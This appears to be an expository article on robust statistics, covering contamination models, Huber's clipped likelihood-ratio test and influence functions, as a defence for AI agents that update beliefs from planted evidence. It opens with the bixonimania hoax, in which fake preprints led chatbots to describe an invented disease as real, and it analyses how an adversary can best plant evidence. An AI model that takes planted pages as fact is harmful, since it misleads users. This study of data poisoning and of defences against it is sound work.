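# Robust statistics as a model for belief updating against planted evidence

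## What goes wrong when someone plants evidence for an agent that updates by Bayes' rule?

Robust statistics deals with data that may be partly wrong. Ordinary methods assume that every observation comes from the process under study, while robust methods assume only that most do, and aim for answers that a few bad observations cannot badly distort. Statisticians have worked on the subject since the 1960s, mostly with faulty instruments and copying errors in mind. The same mathematics applies to an AI agent that revises its beliefs as it reads web pages, documents and messages, because anyone can put a page where such an agent will find it. Planted evidence is an input that someone puts before an agent to change its beliefs, regardless of the truth.

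### An invented disease

In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition called bixonimania, which supposedly turned people's eyelids pink after too much blue light from screens. She and a few colleagues wrote two blog posts about it and put two papers on a preprint server, a site for research that nobody has reviewed yet, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which draws on an April 2026 report in Nature.

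Anyone who read the two papers through would have noticed that they were fake. The first, Izgubljenovic, Tippet and colleagues (2024), *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania*, appeared on 26 April 2024 under a fictitious lead author whose name translates as "lying loser". Its results section reports an accuracy of 92 per cent and describes this as impressive, since "this entire paper is made up". The acknowledgements thank a professor at Starfleet Academy for the use of a lab on the USS Enterprise, and the listed funder is a "Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation". The second, Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep (2024), *Bixonimania*, followed on 6 May, with "r-BS design" in the title. Its methods section describes recruiting "Fifty made-up individuals", some with skin types Q and Z, though the scale runs from I to VI. The "blue" light has a wavelength of 500 to 700 nanometres, which is green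 to red.

Chatbots still described the disease as real. In April 2024, according to Smithsonian magazine, Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive exposure to blue light, and OpenAI's ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms fitted. Some of these replies came from asking about bixonimania by name, which suggests to the chatbot that the disease exists. Osmanovic Thunström gives a milder account than the headline of Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. Given only the symptoms, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis, allergies and other pigmentation problems, and mentioned bixonimania after the user had ruled those out. The answers were still inconsistent in March 2026, when ChatGPT called the condition "probably a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label"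 and a few days later described it as real, as Tangermann reports in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*.

The hoax fooled people too. In *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) studied 250 patients with dark circles around the eyes (periorbital melanosis, or POM). In their discussion, they wrote that "Bixonimania is an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure" and cited the second fake paper. The journal, Cureus, retracted the article in March 2026 after an enquiry from Nature, and the preprint server withdrew the fake trial on 10 April. Osmanovic Thunström thinks the citation made chatbots more confident, because a peer-reviewed journal had now used the name. Nobody seems to have measured this effect, but it is plausible because one planted paper now looked like two sources.

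This evidence about chatbots is anecdotal, and controlled experiments with planted documents are a much better guide. The April replies came before the second paper existed, and for most of that month only the blog posts were online. It is also unclear how the planted material reached the chatbots. Osmanovic Thunström mainly discusses training data, but a few weeks is very short for a training cycle, and live web search would have had the same effect. Still, a handful of pages was enough, even though they contained jokes that a forger who wanted to be believed would have left out.

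### One term in a sum

The standard account of how an agent ought to respond to evidence is Bayes' rule. Take a hypothesis H, say that bixonimania is a real disease. The odds on H are its probability divided by the probability that it is false. The likelihood ratio of an observation is how many times more probable the observation is if H is true than if H is false. The rule is then a single multiplication:

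posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the agent's odds before the observation, and the posterior odds are those it holds afterwards. If the observations are independent of one another once the truth about H is fixed, their ratios multiply, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log(posterior odds) = log(prior odds) + log LR₁ + log LR₂ + … + log LRₙ

Each thing the agent has seen is one term in this sum, and nothing in the rule limits the size of a term.

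Suppose an agent wants to know whether some quantity is 0 or 1. It starts at even odds and receives measurements with normally distributed error of standard deviation 1. Each measurement x adds x − ½ to the natural log odds in favour of 1. A hundred honest measurements that average 0 add −50, which gives odds of about 5 × 10²¹ to 1 that the quantity is 0. If someone then plants a single measurement of 60, it adds 59.5 and brings the total to +9.5. The agent now believes at odds of more than 13,000 to 1 that the quantity is 1. A forger can enter a larger number just as easily, and a value just over 500 would outweigh a thousand honest measurements that average 0.

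A reading of 60 is extremely unlikely under both hypotheses. Its probability density is roughly e⁻¹⁷⁴¹ under one and e⁻¹⁸⁰⁰ under the other. But the agent considers only these two hypotheses, so its update depends only on the ratio of the densities, which is roughly e⁵⁹.

The agent multiplies correctly, but its likelihoods are wrong because neither hypothesis allowed for someone typing in a number. Let π be the probability that someone would plant this exact page if H were false. The page is then at least that probable when H is false, so its likelihood ratio in favor of H cannot exceed 1/π. An agent that ignores hoaxes has no such limit, but one that puts π at 0.01 will multiply its odds on H by at most 100 after seeing the page.

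Some evidence is less dangerous. If the question is whether a coin lands heads 50 or 60 per cent of the time, one toss multiplies the odds of 60 per cent by 1.2 if it lands heads or 0.8 if it lands tails, so a forger has to plant many tosses to change the agent's belief much.

### Accidents and adversaries

Kamath notes in the survey *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) that contamination can be innocent, such as a mistake by whoever compiled the data, or malicious. An allowance for bad data that works well against accidents can be much less effective against an opponent.

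Suppose the agent in the example assumes that 1 per cent of its readings are junk, spread evenly between −100 and 100. A reading of 60 now looks like junk on either hypothesis and leaves the odds unchanged, and no single reading can multiply the odds by more than about 24. An instrument that occasionally produces random numbers in that range therefore does almost no harm. But an adversary who knows what the agent assumes will send readings of about 4, which multiply the odds the most, and about sixteen of these cancel the hundred honest readings. None of the sixteen looks impossible, so only their number could give them away.

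The adversary's task is even easier in data with many dimensions. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) point out in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* that outliers in such data can shift the mean a great deal even when none of them can be identified individually. With 10,000 independent coordinates of standard deviation 1, a genuine point typically lies about 100 units from the mean, so a planted point at that distance does not stand out by itself. If 1 per cent of the points are planted at that distance, all in the same direction, they move the mean by one unit.

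### What the adversary may do

Robust statistics therefore assumes a limit on how much of the data is bad, without guessing what the bad data look like. The contamination fraction, ε, is the share of observations that the statistician assumes to come from an unknown or hostile source. A contamination model specifies what that source may do. Diakonikolas and Kane define the additive, replacement and adaptive models below, and *Distribution Learnability and Robustness* (Ben-David, Bie and colleagues, 2024) defines the subtractive one. X stands for the honest distribution.

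| Model | What reaches the agent | Sees the data first? | In a literature search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Additive (Huber) | draws from (1 − ε)X + εN, where the adversary picks N | no | posting fake papers |
| Subtractive | draws from what is left of X after the adversary removes a share ε of its probability | no | burying unwelcome trials |
| Replacement (total variation) | draws from any distribution that differs from X by at most ε in the probability of any event | no | burying some papers and posting others |
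| Adaptive (strong contamination) | n honest draws, of which the adversary has replaced up to εn | yes | reading the agent's folder, then swapping files |

Bixonimania was additive: the team added pages and removed nothing. Removal sounds like the lesser power, since the agent at least sees only genuine data, but it can do more damage. Ben-David and colleagues prove that any family of distributions that is learnable from clean samples stays learnable under additive contamination, up to an error proportional to ε. For subtractive contamination they construct a counterexample. They start with distributions too complicated to learn and give each one an extra value that turns up now and then and identifies it. With that value in the sample, learning is easy. The adversary deletes it, and what remains is perfectly honest and useless. (These are results about what is possible in principle. Their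 method for the additive case tries every large subset of the data, which no practical system could do.)

In theory, an agent can use the same method whether or not the adversary sees the data before planting evidence. In *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (2024), Blanc and Valiant show that any method that works against an adversary who commits blindly also works against one who looks first, provided the agent collects a larger sample and runs the method on a random part of it. The adversary has seen the whole sample but does not know which part the agent will use. However, the sample size in their guarantee grows with the fourth power of the original, so a method that needs 100 observations could require a hundred million, before any other factors. The guarantee is therefore of little use to an agent with a dozen search results.

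### The breakdown point

The breakdown point of an estimate is the smallest share of bad data that can push it arbitrarily far. Take nine readings of a quantity whose true value is 10:

8, 9, 9, 10, 10, 10, 11, 11, 12

The nine readings have a mean and a median of 10. If someone replaces the 12 with 1,000,000, the mean jumps to about 111,120, while the median, the fifth reading in order of size, is still 10. A larger forgery would move the mean further, without limit, so one bad reading in nine is enough to break it. With n readings, the breakdown point of the mean is 1/n, which shrinks towards zero as honest readings are added.

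The adversary must replace a majority of the readings to break the median. If they replace the four lowest readings with 1,000,000, the median becomes 12, which is wrong but still a real reading. If they replace one more, the median becomes 1,000,000. The breakdown point is five in nine here and approaches one half for large samples.

An agent that applies Bayes' rule with a normal model has the same weakness as the mean, and a sensible prior does not fix it. Suppose the agent starts out believing that the quantity is 10, give or take 1, and assumes that each reading has an error with standard deviation 1. Its prior then counts as one more reading of 10. After the single forgery, its best estimate is about 100,009. Worse, the standard deviation of its posterior is 0.32, exactly what it would have been with honest data, because in this model the agent's confidence depends only on how many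 readings it has and not on whether they agree.

Below the breakdown point, the damage is limited but not zero. For normally distributed data with standard deviation 1, Kamath gives the error of the median as a sum of two terms, one of order 1/√n and one of order ε. More data shrink only the first term. Diakonikolas and Kane explain why no estimator can remove the second. If two normal distributions have means close enough together, the adversary can choose different fakes for each so that the two mixtures are identical. With ε at 10 per cent, this works for means up to about 0.28 standard deviations apart. An agent facing such an adversary would have no grounds for changing its odds between the two distributions, however much data it saw.

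The guarantee also depends on which set of evidence ε is a share of. The bixonimania pages were a tiny part of the web, but at first they were the only pages that contained the word. An agent that searched for it would have found only planted pages, and no method that relies on an honest majority can help in that case.

Where honest sources exist, an obvious remedy is to limit how far any one source can move the agent. One way is clipping, which replaces every likelihood ratio beyond some limit with the limit itself, as Peter Huber's robust test does. But an agent that allows no ratio above 10 and starts at a million to one against a hypothesis needs at least six separate pieces of evidence to reach even odds, however strong the first one is. The delay helps if the first piece was a fake trial of blue light, but does harm if it was the first accurate report of a new disease. How far should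 one input be able to move an agent, and what does the agent lose by limiting it?

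## How far should one report move a choice between two hypotheses?

*A Robust Version of the Probability Ratio Test* (Huber, 1965) gives an exact answer for a choice between two hypotheses. Huber wanted a test in which a few bad observations could never override the majority. The agent should still multiply likelihood ratios, but first clip any that are too high or too low. The contamination fraction and the two hypotheses determine the limits, so nobody has to choose them by judgment.

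### Building the test

Let P₁ be the distribution of an honest observation if some claim is true, and P₀ its distribution if the claim is false. The likelihood ratio of an observation x is r(x) = p₁(x)/p₀(x), where p₁(x) and p₀(x) are the probabilities of x under P₁ and P₀.

Huber first replaced each distribution with a neighbourhood, using the additive contamination model. The neighbourhood of P₀ contains every mixture (1 − ε)P₀ + εN, where N can be any distribution, and the neighbourhood of P₁ has the same form. The agent has to decide which neighbourhood its data came from without knowing N.

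The next step is to find the adversary's best move. Suppose the claim is false and the adversary wants the agent to believe it. The most useful things to plant are observations with the highest ratios. But planting them makes them more common when the claim is false, which lowers the ratio they deserve. Once the highest ratios have come down to the level of the next highest, the adversary does best to plant some of both, and so on until the whole share ε is spent. By then every ratio that started above some level b has come down to exactly b. If the claim is true and the adversary wants the agent to reject it, the same process lifts the lowest ratios to a level a. The result is the least favourable pair, the two distributions in the two neighbourhoods that are hardest to tell apart:

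q₀(x) = (1 − ε) p₀(x) where r(x) < b, and (1 − ε) p₁(x)/b where r(x) ≥ b

q₁(x) = (1 − ε) p₁(x) where r(x) > a, and (1 − ε) a p₀(x) where r(x) ≤ a

Dividing the second by the first gives the ratio that the agent should use. The factors (1 − ε) cancel, leaving the clipped likelihood ratio, which equals r(x) when r(x) is between a and b, a when r(x) is below a, and b when r(x) is above b.

The probabilities in each distribution must add up to 1, and this fixes the two limits:

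P₁(r ≥ b)/b − P₀(r ≥ b) = ε/(1 − ε)

a P₀(r ≤ a) − P₁(r ≤ a) = ε/(1 − ε)

Since P₁(r ≥ b) is at most 1, the first equation also implies that b cannot exceed (1 − ε)/ε. An agent that expects 1 per cent of its observations to be planted should therefore never let a single observation multiply its odds by more than 99.

No test can guarantee fewer errors than the clipped test makes against the least favourable pair, because the best possible test against that pair uses their likelihood ratio, which is the clipped one. We also need to show that no other choice of N causes the clipped test to make more errors. Suppose the claim is false, and take any threshold t between a and b. An honest observation has a ratio above t with probability P₀(r > t), and a planted one does with probability at most 1, so the clipped ratio exceeds t with probability at most (1 − ε)P₀(r > t) + ε. Under q₀ the probability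 equals this bound for every t, because all the planted observations sit at the cap. *Old Bands, New Tracks* (2015) calls this property *stochastic dominance*. It carries over from one ratio to a product of independent ones, so the clipped test is optimal for any finite number of observations, as *Asymptotically Minimax Robust Likelihood Ratio Test* (2026) also notes.

In the previous section's example, an agent was deciding whether a quantity was 0 or 1 from readings with a standard deviation of 1, and an adversary forged a reading of 60. With ε at 1 per cent, the equations give limits of about 4.85 and 1/4.85. Any reading above 2.08 now counts as 2.08, so the forgery adds 1.58 to the log odds instead of 59.5. If the quantity is really 0, a hundred honest readings lower the log odds by about 44 on average, instead of 50, and the adversary needs about 28 forgeries to cancel them.

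The clipped test counts the 60 as much as a reading of 2.08, even though the 60 is obviously fake. Discarding it would offer little protection against plausible forgeries, like the readings of about 4 in the previous section. Fauß, Zoubir and Poor (2021) point out in *Minimax Robust Detection* that the worst outliers for a test look like genuine data from the hypothesis the agent ought to reject, not like extreme values.

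### When no test works

As ε grows, the cap b falls and the floor a rises until both equal 1. Every observation then has a ratio of 1 and the agent learns nothing. Let D be the total variation distance between P₀ and P₁, the largest difference between an event's probabilities under the two distributions. Setting b to 1 in the first equation gives D = ε/(1 − ε), so the neighbourhoods meet when ε reaches D/(1 + D). If the adversary can replace honest observations as well as add fakes, the neighbourhoods already meet at ε = D/2.

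For the coin that lands heads either 50 or 60 per cent of the time, D is 0.1, and the limit for an adversary who only adds tosses is one in eleven. Ten parts of the 60 per cent coin mixed with one part planted tails give heads 54.5 per cent of the time, and so do ten parts of the 50 per cent coin mixed with one part planted heads. A single planted toss does little damage, as the previous section found, but when one toss in eleven is planted this way, no number of tosses can show which coin is in use.

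The limit on how much bad data a test can tolerate differs from the breakdown point of an estimate. The median tolerates nearly half bad data whatever it is estimating. Fauß and colleagues stress that a test's limit depends on the hypotheses being compared, and that no better method can raise it.

### A report worth 9,000 to 1

Suppose an honest source would make a particular report with probability 0.9 if a claim is true and 0.0001 if it is false, a likelihood ratio of 9,000. An agent that initially gives the claim a probability of 1 in 1,000, and assumes the report is honest, will raise that probability to 90 per cent.

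Now let ε be 0.01. In the worst case, an adversary plants the report whenever the claim is false and never when it is true. The report's probability is then 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891 if the claim is true, and 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 = 0.010099 if it is false. The ratio is about 88, and the agent ends up giving the claim a probability of about 8 per cent. A second, independent report multiplies the odds by 88 again and raises that probability to about 89 per cent.

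The original factor of 9,000 was so large almost entirely because a false report was so improbable. A 1 per cent chance of planting is a hundred times larger than the chance of a false report, so it greatly reduces that factor. It hardly changes the effect of evidence in the other direction. If the source is silent, the agent now divides its odds by about 9 instead of 10, because silence was never rare under either hypothesis.

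The choice of ε matters a good deal here:

| ε | Most that one report can multiply the odds | Probability after one report, from 1 in 1,000 | Independent reports needed to pass 50 per cent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 9,000 | 90% | 1 |
| 0.0001 | 4,500 | 82% | 1 |
| 0.001 | 817 | 45% | 2 |
| 0.01 | 88 | 8% | 2 |
| 0.1 | 8 | 0.8% | 4 |

"Independent" in the last column means that a fake in one place does not make a fake in another more likely. This is a strong assumption, and it is false for copied reports.

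### The same cap from Bayes' rule

Clipping gives almost the same result here as Bayes' rule does for an agent that allows for hoaxes, which also has a cap, as the previous section showed. Suppose each report has a 1 per cent chance of coming from an adversary who makes the claim whether or not it is true. The report's probability is then 0.891 + 0.01 = 0.901 if the claim is true and 0.010099 if it is false. The ratio is 89, compared with 88 for the clipped test. The ratios differ slightly because this adversary also plants the report when the claim is true.

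After one report, the Bayesian agent puts the probability of the claim at 8 per cent, and it also puts the probability that the report was planted at 91 per cent. The physicist E. T. Jaynes used this kind of reasoning in *Queer uses for probability theory* (2012) to explain why experiments with a Mrs Stewart could never convince him of extrasensory perception. He thought deception more probable than extrasensory perception to begin with, so more sensational results were stronger evidence against chance but made him believe in deception.

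Forensic scientists face the same problem with DNA, and they don't need a special robust rule to handle it. The probability that a random person's profile matches a sample may be one in 90 billion, but if the laboratory reports a false match once in a thousand cases, a reported match multiplies the odds by only about a thousand. Thompson, Taroni and Aitken (2003), in *How the Probability of a False Positive Affects the Value of DNA Evidence*, argue that even a small error rate can matter greatly for this reason. The Australian Law Reform Commission's *Presentation of DNA evidence* records the suggestion that match probabilities are irrelevant when tampering or laboratory error is far more likely than a chance match.

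One reason to still use Huber's test is that the Bayesian agent has to guess what a hostile source would do. If it thinks such a source would make this claim only half the time, the ratio rises from 89 to 176, and if that guess is wrong, the agent moves too far. Huber's test doesn't need this guess, because its limits hold for every possible N.

Unlike the clipped test, a Bayesian agent can model a source that is hostile all the time. If a source has a 1 per cent chance of being hostile throughout, two reports from it have a combined likelihood ratio of only about 81, so the second adds nothing. The clipped test would multiply 88 by 88, because it assumes that each observation has its own separate chance of being planted. Clipping also discards the original ratio of 9,000. Huber recognised that this might lose information, and remarked that the discordant minority could be "a prime source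 of information for improving the theoretical model".

### Getting ε wrong

An agent on the open web has no good way to measure ε, so it matters how much harm a wrong value does. In *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026) found that a very small change in ε can enormously change how many observations a test needs before its two worst-case error probabilities add up to at most 0.1.

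The example has three possible observations. Two are common and nearly uninformative. The third appears only if the claim is true, and rarely even then. If its rate is 2 in a million when the claim is true, the probabilities of the two common observations differ between the hypotheses by 10 and 8 in a million.

With no planting, the agent can just wait for the sign, which takes roughly half a million observations. If 1.8 in a million observations are planted, the sign is still slightly more frequent when the claim is true, and the agent needs about 190 million observations. If 2 in a million are planted, the adversary can fake the sign as often as it would appear naturally. The sign is then worthless, and the agent has to rely on the faint differences between the common observations, which takes around 16 billion. Raising contamination from 1.8 to 2 in a million therefore multiplies the data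 needed by about 80. The theory gives the numbers of observations only up to a constant factor, but the comparison between them is sound.

In general, suppose the sign's rate is 2s. Vallinayagam and colleagues prove that lowering the contamination ε by s^(1+t) from the level that cancels the sign reduces the amount of data needed from the order of 1/s² to the order of 1/s^(1+2t), for any t between 0 and ½. As s shrinks, this change becomes a negligible fraction of ε, but the amounts of data needed still differ by a power of s. The instability is limited as long as ε is at most D/4. The amount of data needed then lies between the order of 1/D and the order of 1/D², and changes in ε of the order of ε² alter it by at most a constant factor.

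Overestimating ε only means that the agent needs more data. An agent that knows that ε lies in some range should therefore use the top of the range, and will then have the promised error rate wherever in the range the true value is. Underestimating ε can be much worse. Suppose the agent in the example assumes 1.8 planted observations in a million when there are really 2.0, and the claim is false. It treats each fake sign as weak evidence for the claim, with a ratio of about 1.11, but together the fake signs still outweigh the common observations, which count very slightly against the claim. On average each new observation moves the agent slightly towards the false claim, and with enough data the agent becomes certain that the claim is true.

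The example is sensitive to the choice of ε because its only good evidence is about as rare as the fakes. The choice matters much less for the report that favours the claim by 9,000 to 1. Suppose the claim is false and an agent consults many sources, each of which either carries the report or stays silent. With the limits set for ε = 0.01, a planted report adds about 4.5 to the log odds and a silence subtracts about 2.2, so the agent goes wrong only when roughly a third of the sources carry planted reports. Without clipping it would go wrong at about a fifth, and no test can withstand more than 47 per cent. A rough guess at ε is therefore good enough for an agent with plenty of decent evidence, but not for one that searches a mass of uninformative data for a single telltale sign.

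The results on different kinds of adversary are more reassuring. Blanc and Valiant's general guarantee against an adversary who sees the data first required the sample to grow with the fourth power of its original size. For two known hypotheses, Vallinayagam and colleagues show that designing the test for a slightly larger ε and collecting a constant factor more data is enough. The constant depends on how slight the increase in ε is, and in an unstable case even a slight increase can require much more data. Clipping makes this possible because replacing one observation can change the log of the product by at most log b − log a, however much the adversary knows.

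A test that withstands additive contamination at 2ε needs at least as much data, up to a constant factor, as one that withstands replacement at ε. Removing observations is therefore no worse than adding them, again up to a constant factor, when the agent already knows both candidate distributions. Ben-David and colleagues found that removal is worse when the agent has to learn an unknown distribution.

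Clipping is suited to cases where a few observations may be entirely bogus. Fauß and colleagues derive the best tests for other cases. If the agent can put a ceiling on how often a hostile source would produce each observation, it may only need to dampen high ratios without capping them, because extreme fakes are too rare to justify the information lost by capping. If every observation may be slightly off, as with a badly calibrated instrument, the best test can ignore weak evidence altogether, since small errors in the same direction would otherwise add up. For planted documents, it seems most natural to assume that a few observations are entirely bogus.

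### Reading until the evidence is enough

So far the agent has collected a fixed number of observations before deciding, but a search agent usually reads one page at a time and stops when it is confident enough. This makes a wrong decision by chance more likely, because the agent can stop whenever the evidence happens to look strongest. Huber's paper covered a sequential version in which the agent stops when the clipped product leaves a fixed interval, but it did not explain how to choose the interval for a given error rate.

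Saha and Ramdas (2024), in *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives*, solve this by turning the clipped ratio into a bet. The agent starts with one unit of money and bets that the claim is true. Each observation multiplies its money by

clipped ratio of x / (average clipped ratio under P₀ + (b − a)ε)

The denominator is an upper limit on the average clipped ratio when the claim is false. Planting a share ε of the evidence can raise the average by at most ε times the distance between the floor and the cap, and the second term allows for that increase. If the claim is false, the agent therefore cannot expect to gain from any bet, whatever the adversary does. Ville's inequality then limits the probability of its money ever reaching 1/α to at most α.

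The agent can check its money after every page and stop at any time. If it accepts the claim only when its money reaches 1,000, the probability that it accepts a false claim is at most 1 in 1,000, even if it would otherwise keep reading forever. In the 9,000-to-1 example, the denominator is about 1.0001, so the correction has almost no effect. Two such reports in a row take the agent from 1 to about 7,800. If a silent source comes between them, the agent has only about 857 and must keep reading.

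This version also allows the adversary to adapt to everything the agent has seen. But at every step, given the past, the next observation may differ from an honest one with probability at most ε. So the guarantee does not cover an adversary who controls 1 per cent of all pages and gets them to the top of the search results. Two planted pages read first would be enough to pass 1,000, and the agent would stop without seeing the honest ones. Reading in a random order would help, if the agent can get the whole list.

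Saha and Ramdas tested the method on simulated readings, replacing a share of them with draws from a very spread-out distribution. When the claim was false and 1 per cent of the readings were contaminated, the robust bets did not grow, while the ordinary product of ratios swung wildly. The simulations used random contamination, which is easier to withstand than plausible readings planted on purpose, so the case for protection against planting depends on the theorem.

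When nobody is cheating, the limits slow the agent moderately. For readings with a standard deviation of 1 and a quantity that is either 0 or 1, the limits for ε = 0.01 reduce the growth of the log of the agent's money from 0.5 to about 0.43 per reading, so the agent needs roughly 17 per cent more readings to reach the same threshold. Saha and Ramdas prove that this reduction in growth vanishes as ε goes to zero, provided the ordinary test has a finite growth rate.

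### More than two hypotheses

Most questions an agent looks into have more than two possible answers, and Huber's result does not extend neatly to them. With two hypotheses, the adversary has only one pair to confuse, and one way of planting evidence is the worst for every sample size and threshold. If there are three hypotheses, A, B and C, making A look like B can make A easier to tell from C. Fauß and colleagues explain that, as a result, no single set of least favourable distributions exists in general for a fixed sample size greater than one.

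Sequential tests avoid this problem, but the agent must recompute the least favourable distributions after each observation, because they depend on which hypotheses are currently best supported. This takes a lot of computation even for three simple hypotheses. Comparing the hypotheses two at a time and clipping each ratio needs less computation. It also keeps any one observation from dominating, but it loses Huber's guarantee. When the agent compares A with B, the data may come from C, and the limits for A and B weren't designed for that case.

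## What does an influence function measure, and which updating rules keep it bounded?

An agent often has to estimate a quantity that could take any value in a range, such as the effect of a drug. There is then no single likelihood ratio to clip, but the agent can use the influence function, which measures how fast an estimate changes when one extra observation is given a very small weight. *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (Hampel, 1974) describes it as essentially the first derivative of an estimator.

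Let F be the distribution of the agent's readings and T(F) the estimate it computes from them. Replace a small share ε of the readings with copies of one value x, and write δₓ for the distribution that always gives x. The influence of x is then

IF(x) = limit, as ε → 0, of [T((1 − ε)F + εδₓ) − T(F)] / ε

An agent that adds one reading x to n others gives it a weight of 1/(n + 1), so the agent's estimate moves by roughly IF(x)/(n + 1). The gross-error sensitivity is the largest absolute value of IF(x) over all x. An estimator has bounded influence if this number is finite.

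### Four estimators compared

Suppose the honest readings are normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 1.

The mean of the mixture is εx, so the influence of a reading on the mean is simply x, and it has no limit.

If a share ε of the readings lies far to the right, the median moves right until it has passed a share ε/2 of the readings. The density of the honest readings at the centre is about 0.4, so the median moves by about 1.25ε. Any reading above the centre therefore has an influence of 1.25, and any reading below it has an influence of −1.25, however far away it is.

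Huber's estimator is a compromise between the two. It picks the value with the smallest total loss, where each reading's loss is half its squared distance from that value up to a distance c and grows linearly beyond that. This is equivalent to clipping each signed distance to between −c and c and choosing the value at which the clipped distances sum to zero. A reading's influence is its clipped distance divided by the share of honest readings within c of the estimate, because only those readings' clipped distances change when the estimate moves. If c is 1.345, the share is 82 per cent and the influence never exceeds 1.64.

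A redescending estimator goes further and gives very distant readings no influence. Tukey's biweight, a common example, multiplies each distance u by (1 − u²/k²)² and sets the influence to zero for distances beyond k.

| Estimator | Influence of a reading at 1 | at 2 | at 4 | at 60 | Largest influence | Efficiency on clean data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 1 | 2 | 4 | 60 | no limit | 100% |
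| Median | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 64% |
| Huber, c = 1.345 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 1.64 | 1.64 | 1.64 | 95% |
| Biweight, k = 4.685 | 1.20 | 1.76 | 0.39 | 0 | 1.77 | 95% |

The last column shows how precise each estimator is, relative to the mean, when no evidence is planted. An efficiency of 64 per cent means that the median of 100 readings is only as precise as the mean of 64. This figure follows from the influence function, because the variance of these estimators in large samples is the average squared influence divided by the number of readings. For the median that average is 1.25², or about 1.57, and 1/1.57 is 64 per cent. An agent therefore needs 57 per cent more readings with the median than with the mean, but only 5 per cent more with Huber's estimator. TU Berlin's *Robust Estimation* gives 1.345 and 4.685 as the constants that produce 95 per cent efficiency.

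As in the earlier examples, a plausible forgery moves the biweight more than an extreme one does. The biweight ignores the reading of 60, but a reading of about 2.1 has an influence of 1.77, slightly more than any reading can have on Huber's estimator.

### From an estimate to a posterior

An agent that reasons with probabilities has a whole posterior, and planted evidence can change any part of it. Marusic, Avella Medina and Rush (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for M-posteriors*, therefore apply the same derivative to the posterior density at each possible value θ. This is the posterior influence function. For readings with normal errors of standard deviation 1, their general formula reduces to

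PIF(x; θ) = n π(θ) (x − x̄)(θ − m)

Here n is the number of readings, x̄ is their average, π(θ) is the posterior density at θ and m is the posterior mean. A reading above the average raises the density of every value above m and lowers the density of every value below it. The size of the change is proportional to x − x̄, so an adversary can make it as large as they like. (The factor n is harmless, because the weight ε of a single reading is about 1/n.)

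Whether the influence is bounded depends mainly on the score, the rate at which the loss for a reading changes with θ. In the normal model, the loss is half the squared distance and the score is the distance. Marusic and colleagues prove that a bounded score gives a bounded posterior influence function, under mild conditions on the prior or the loss. Conversely, they prove that if the loss is convex and its score grows without limit as x does, no prior, however sceptical, can keep the influence bounded unless it puts all its probability on a single value of θ, so the likelihood has to change.

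Even if the effect on the density at each value is bounded, the effect on the posterior mean may not be, because a small amount of probability very far away can shift an average a great deal. If the score is bounded, a prior with finite variance is enough to bound the effect on the mean.

### How much one observation matters

There is a simple formula for the influence of an observation on any posterior expectation. Ohkubo and Iba (2026), in *PosCoSeA*, set out the proof. Give each observation xᵢ a weight wᵢ, where 1 counts it normally and 0 deletes it, and write sᵢ(θ) for its log-likelihood, log p(xᵢ | θ). The weighted posterior is proportional to

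L(θ) = prior(θ) × exp(w₁s₁(θ) + … + wₙsₙ(θ))

Let A(θ) be whatever the agent wants to know, such as θ itself, or a function that is 1 if a claim is true and 0 if it is false. Its posterior expectation is N/D, where N is the integral of A(θ)L(θ) and D is the integral of L(θ). Differentiating L(θ) with respect to wᵢ just multiplies it by sᵢ(θ). The quotient rule then gives

dE[A]/dwᵢ = E[A sᵢ] − E[A] E[sᵢ] = Cov(A, sᵢ)

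As an observation's weight increases, the agent's estimate of A changes at a rate equal to the posterior covariance between A and the observation's log-likelihood. An observation therefore moves the estimate only if its probability tends to rise or fall with A across the values of θ that the agent still finds plausible.

In the normal model, the covariance is v(x − m), where v is the posterior variance. The agent from the first section started with a prior of 10 give or take 1 and had nine honest readings averaging 10. Its posterior variance is 0.1, so the formula gives a shift of 0.1 × 50 = 5 for a tenth reading of 60, compared with a true shift of about 4.5.

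For a choice between two hypotheses, the covariance is p(1 − p) × log LR, where p is the probability of the claim and LR is the likelihood ratio. Huber's test clips the same log LR term. Because p(1 − p) is largest at p = 1/2, an undecided agent is the easiest to move.

However, the formula describes only the effect of a small first step, and it can be badly wrong about the effect of the whole report. For the agent that starts at 1 in 1,000 and receives the report with a likelihood ratio of 9,000, the slope at the starting point is about 0.009, which suggests that the report will raise the probability to about 1 per cent. The report actually raises it to 90 per cent, because the slope steepens as the agent becomes less sure that the claim is false.

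Ohkubo and Iba use the formula to estimate the effect of removing an observation without recomputing the posterior. In simulations with 50, 100 and 200 observations, and a model deliberately wrong about how much the data vary, the estimates correlated strongly with the results of refitting the model. An agent could use the same shortcut to find out which of its sources a conclusion depends on. *Bayesian measures of leverage and influence* (2025) describes a related measure, the posterior variance of an observation's log-likelihood, which indicates how much the observation moves the posterior as a whole. Similar derivatives can help trace a neural network's behaviour to its training examples.

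### Heavier tails

The most conventional remedy changes the likelihood but keeps Bayes' rule. An agent that assumes normally distributed errors treats large errors as almost impossible, so it has to move its estimate to explain a distant reading. A heavy-tailed distribution, such as Student's t, makes large errors rare but plausible.

*Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution* (O'Hagan and Pericchi, 2012) reviews fifty years of work on conflicts between sources of information. Models built from normal distributions typically produce a compromise, which can contradict every source. With heavy-tailed models, the result typically stays close to one source, and the other's influence gradually fades toward zero as the conflict grows.

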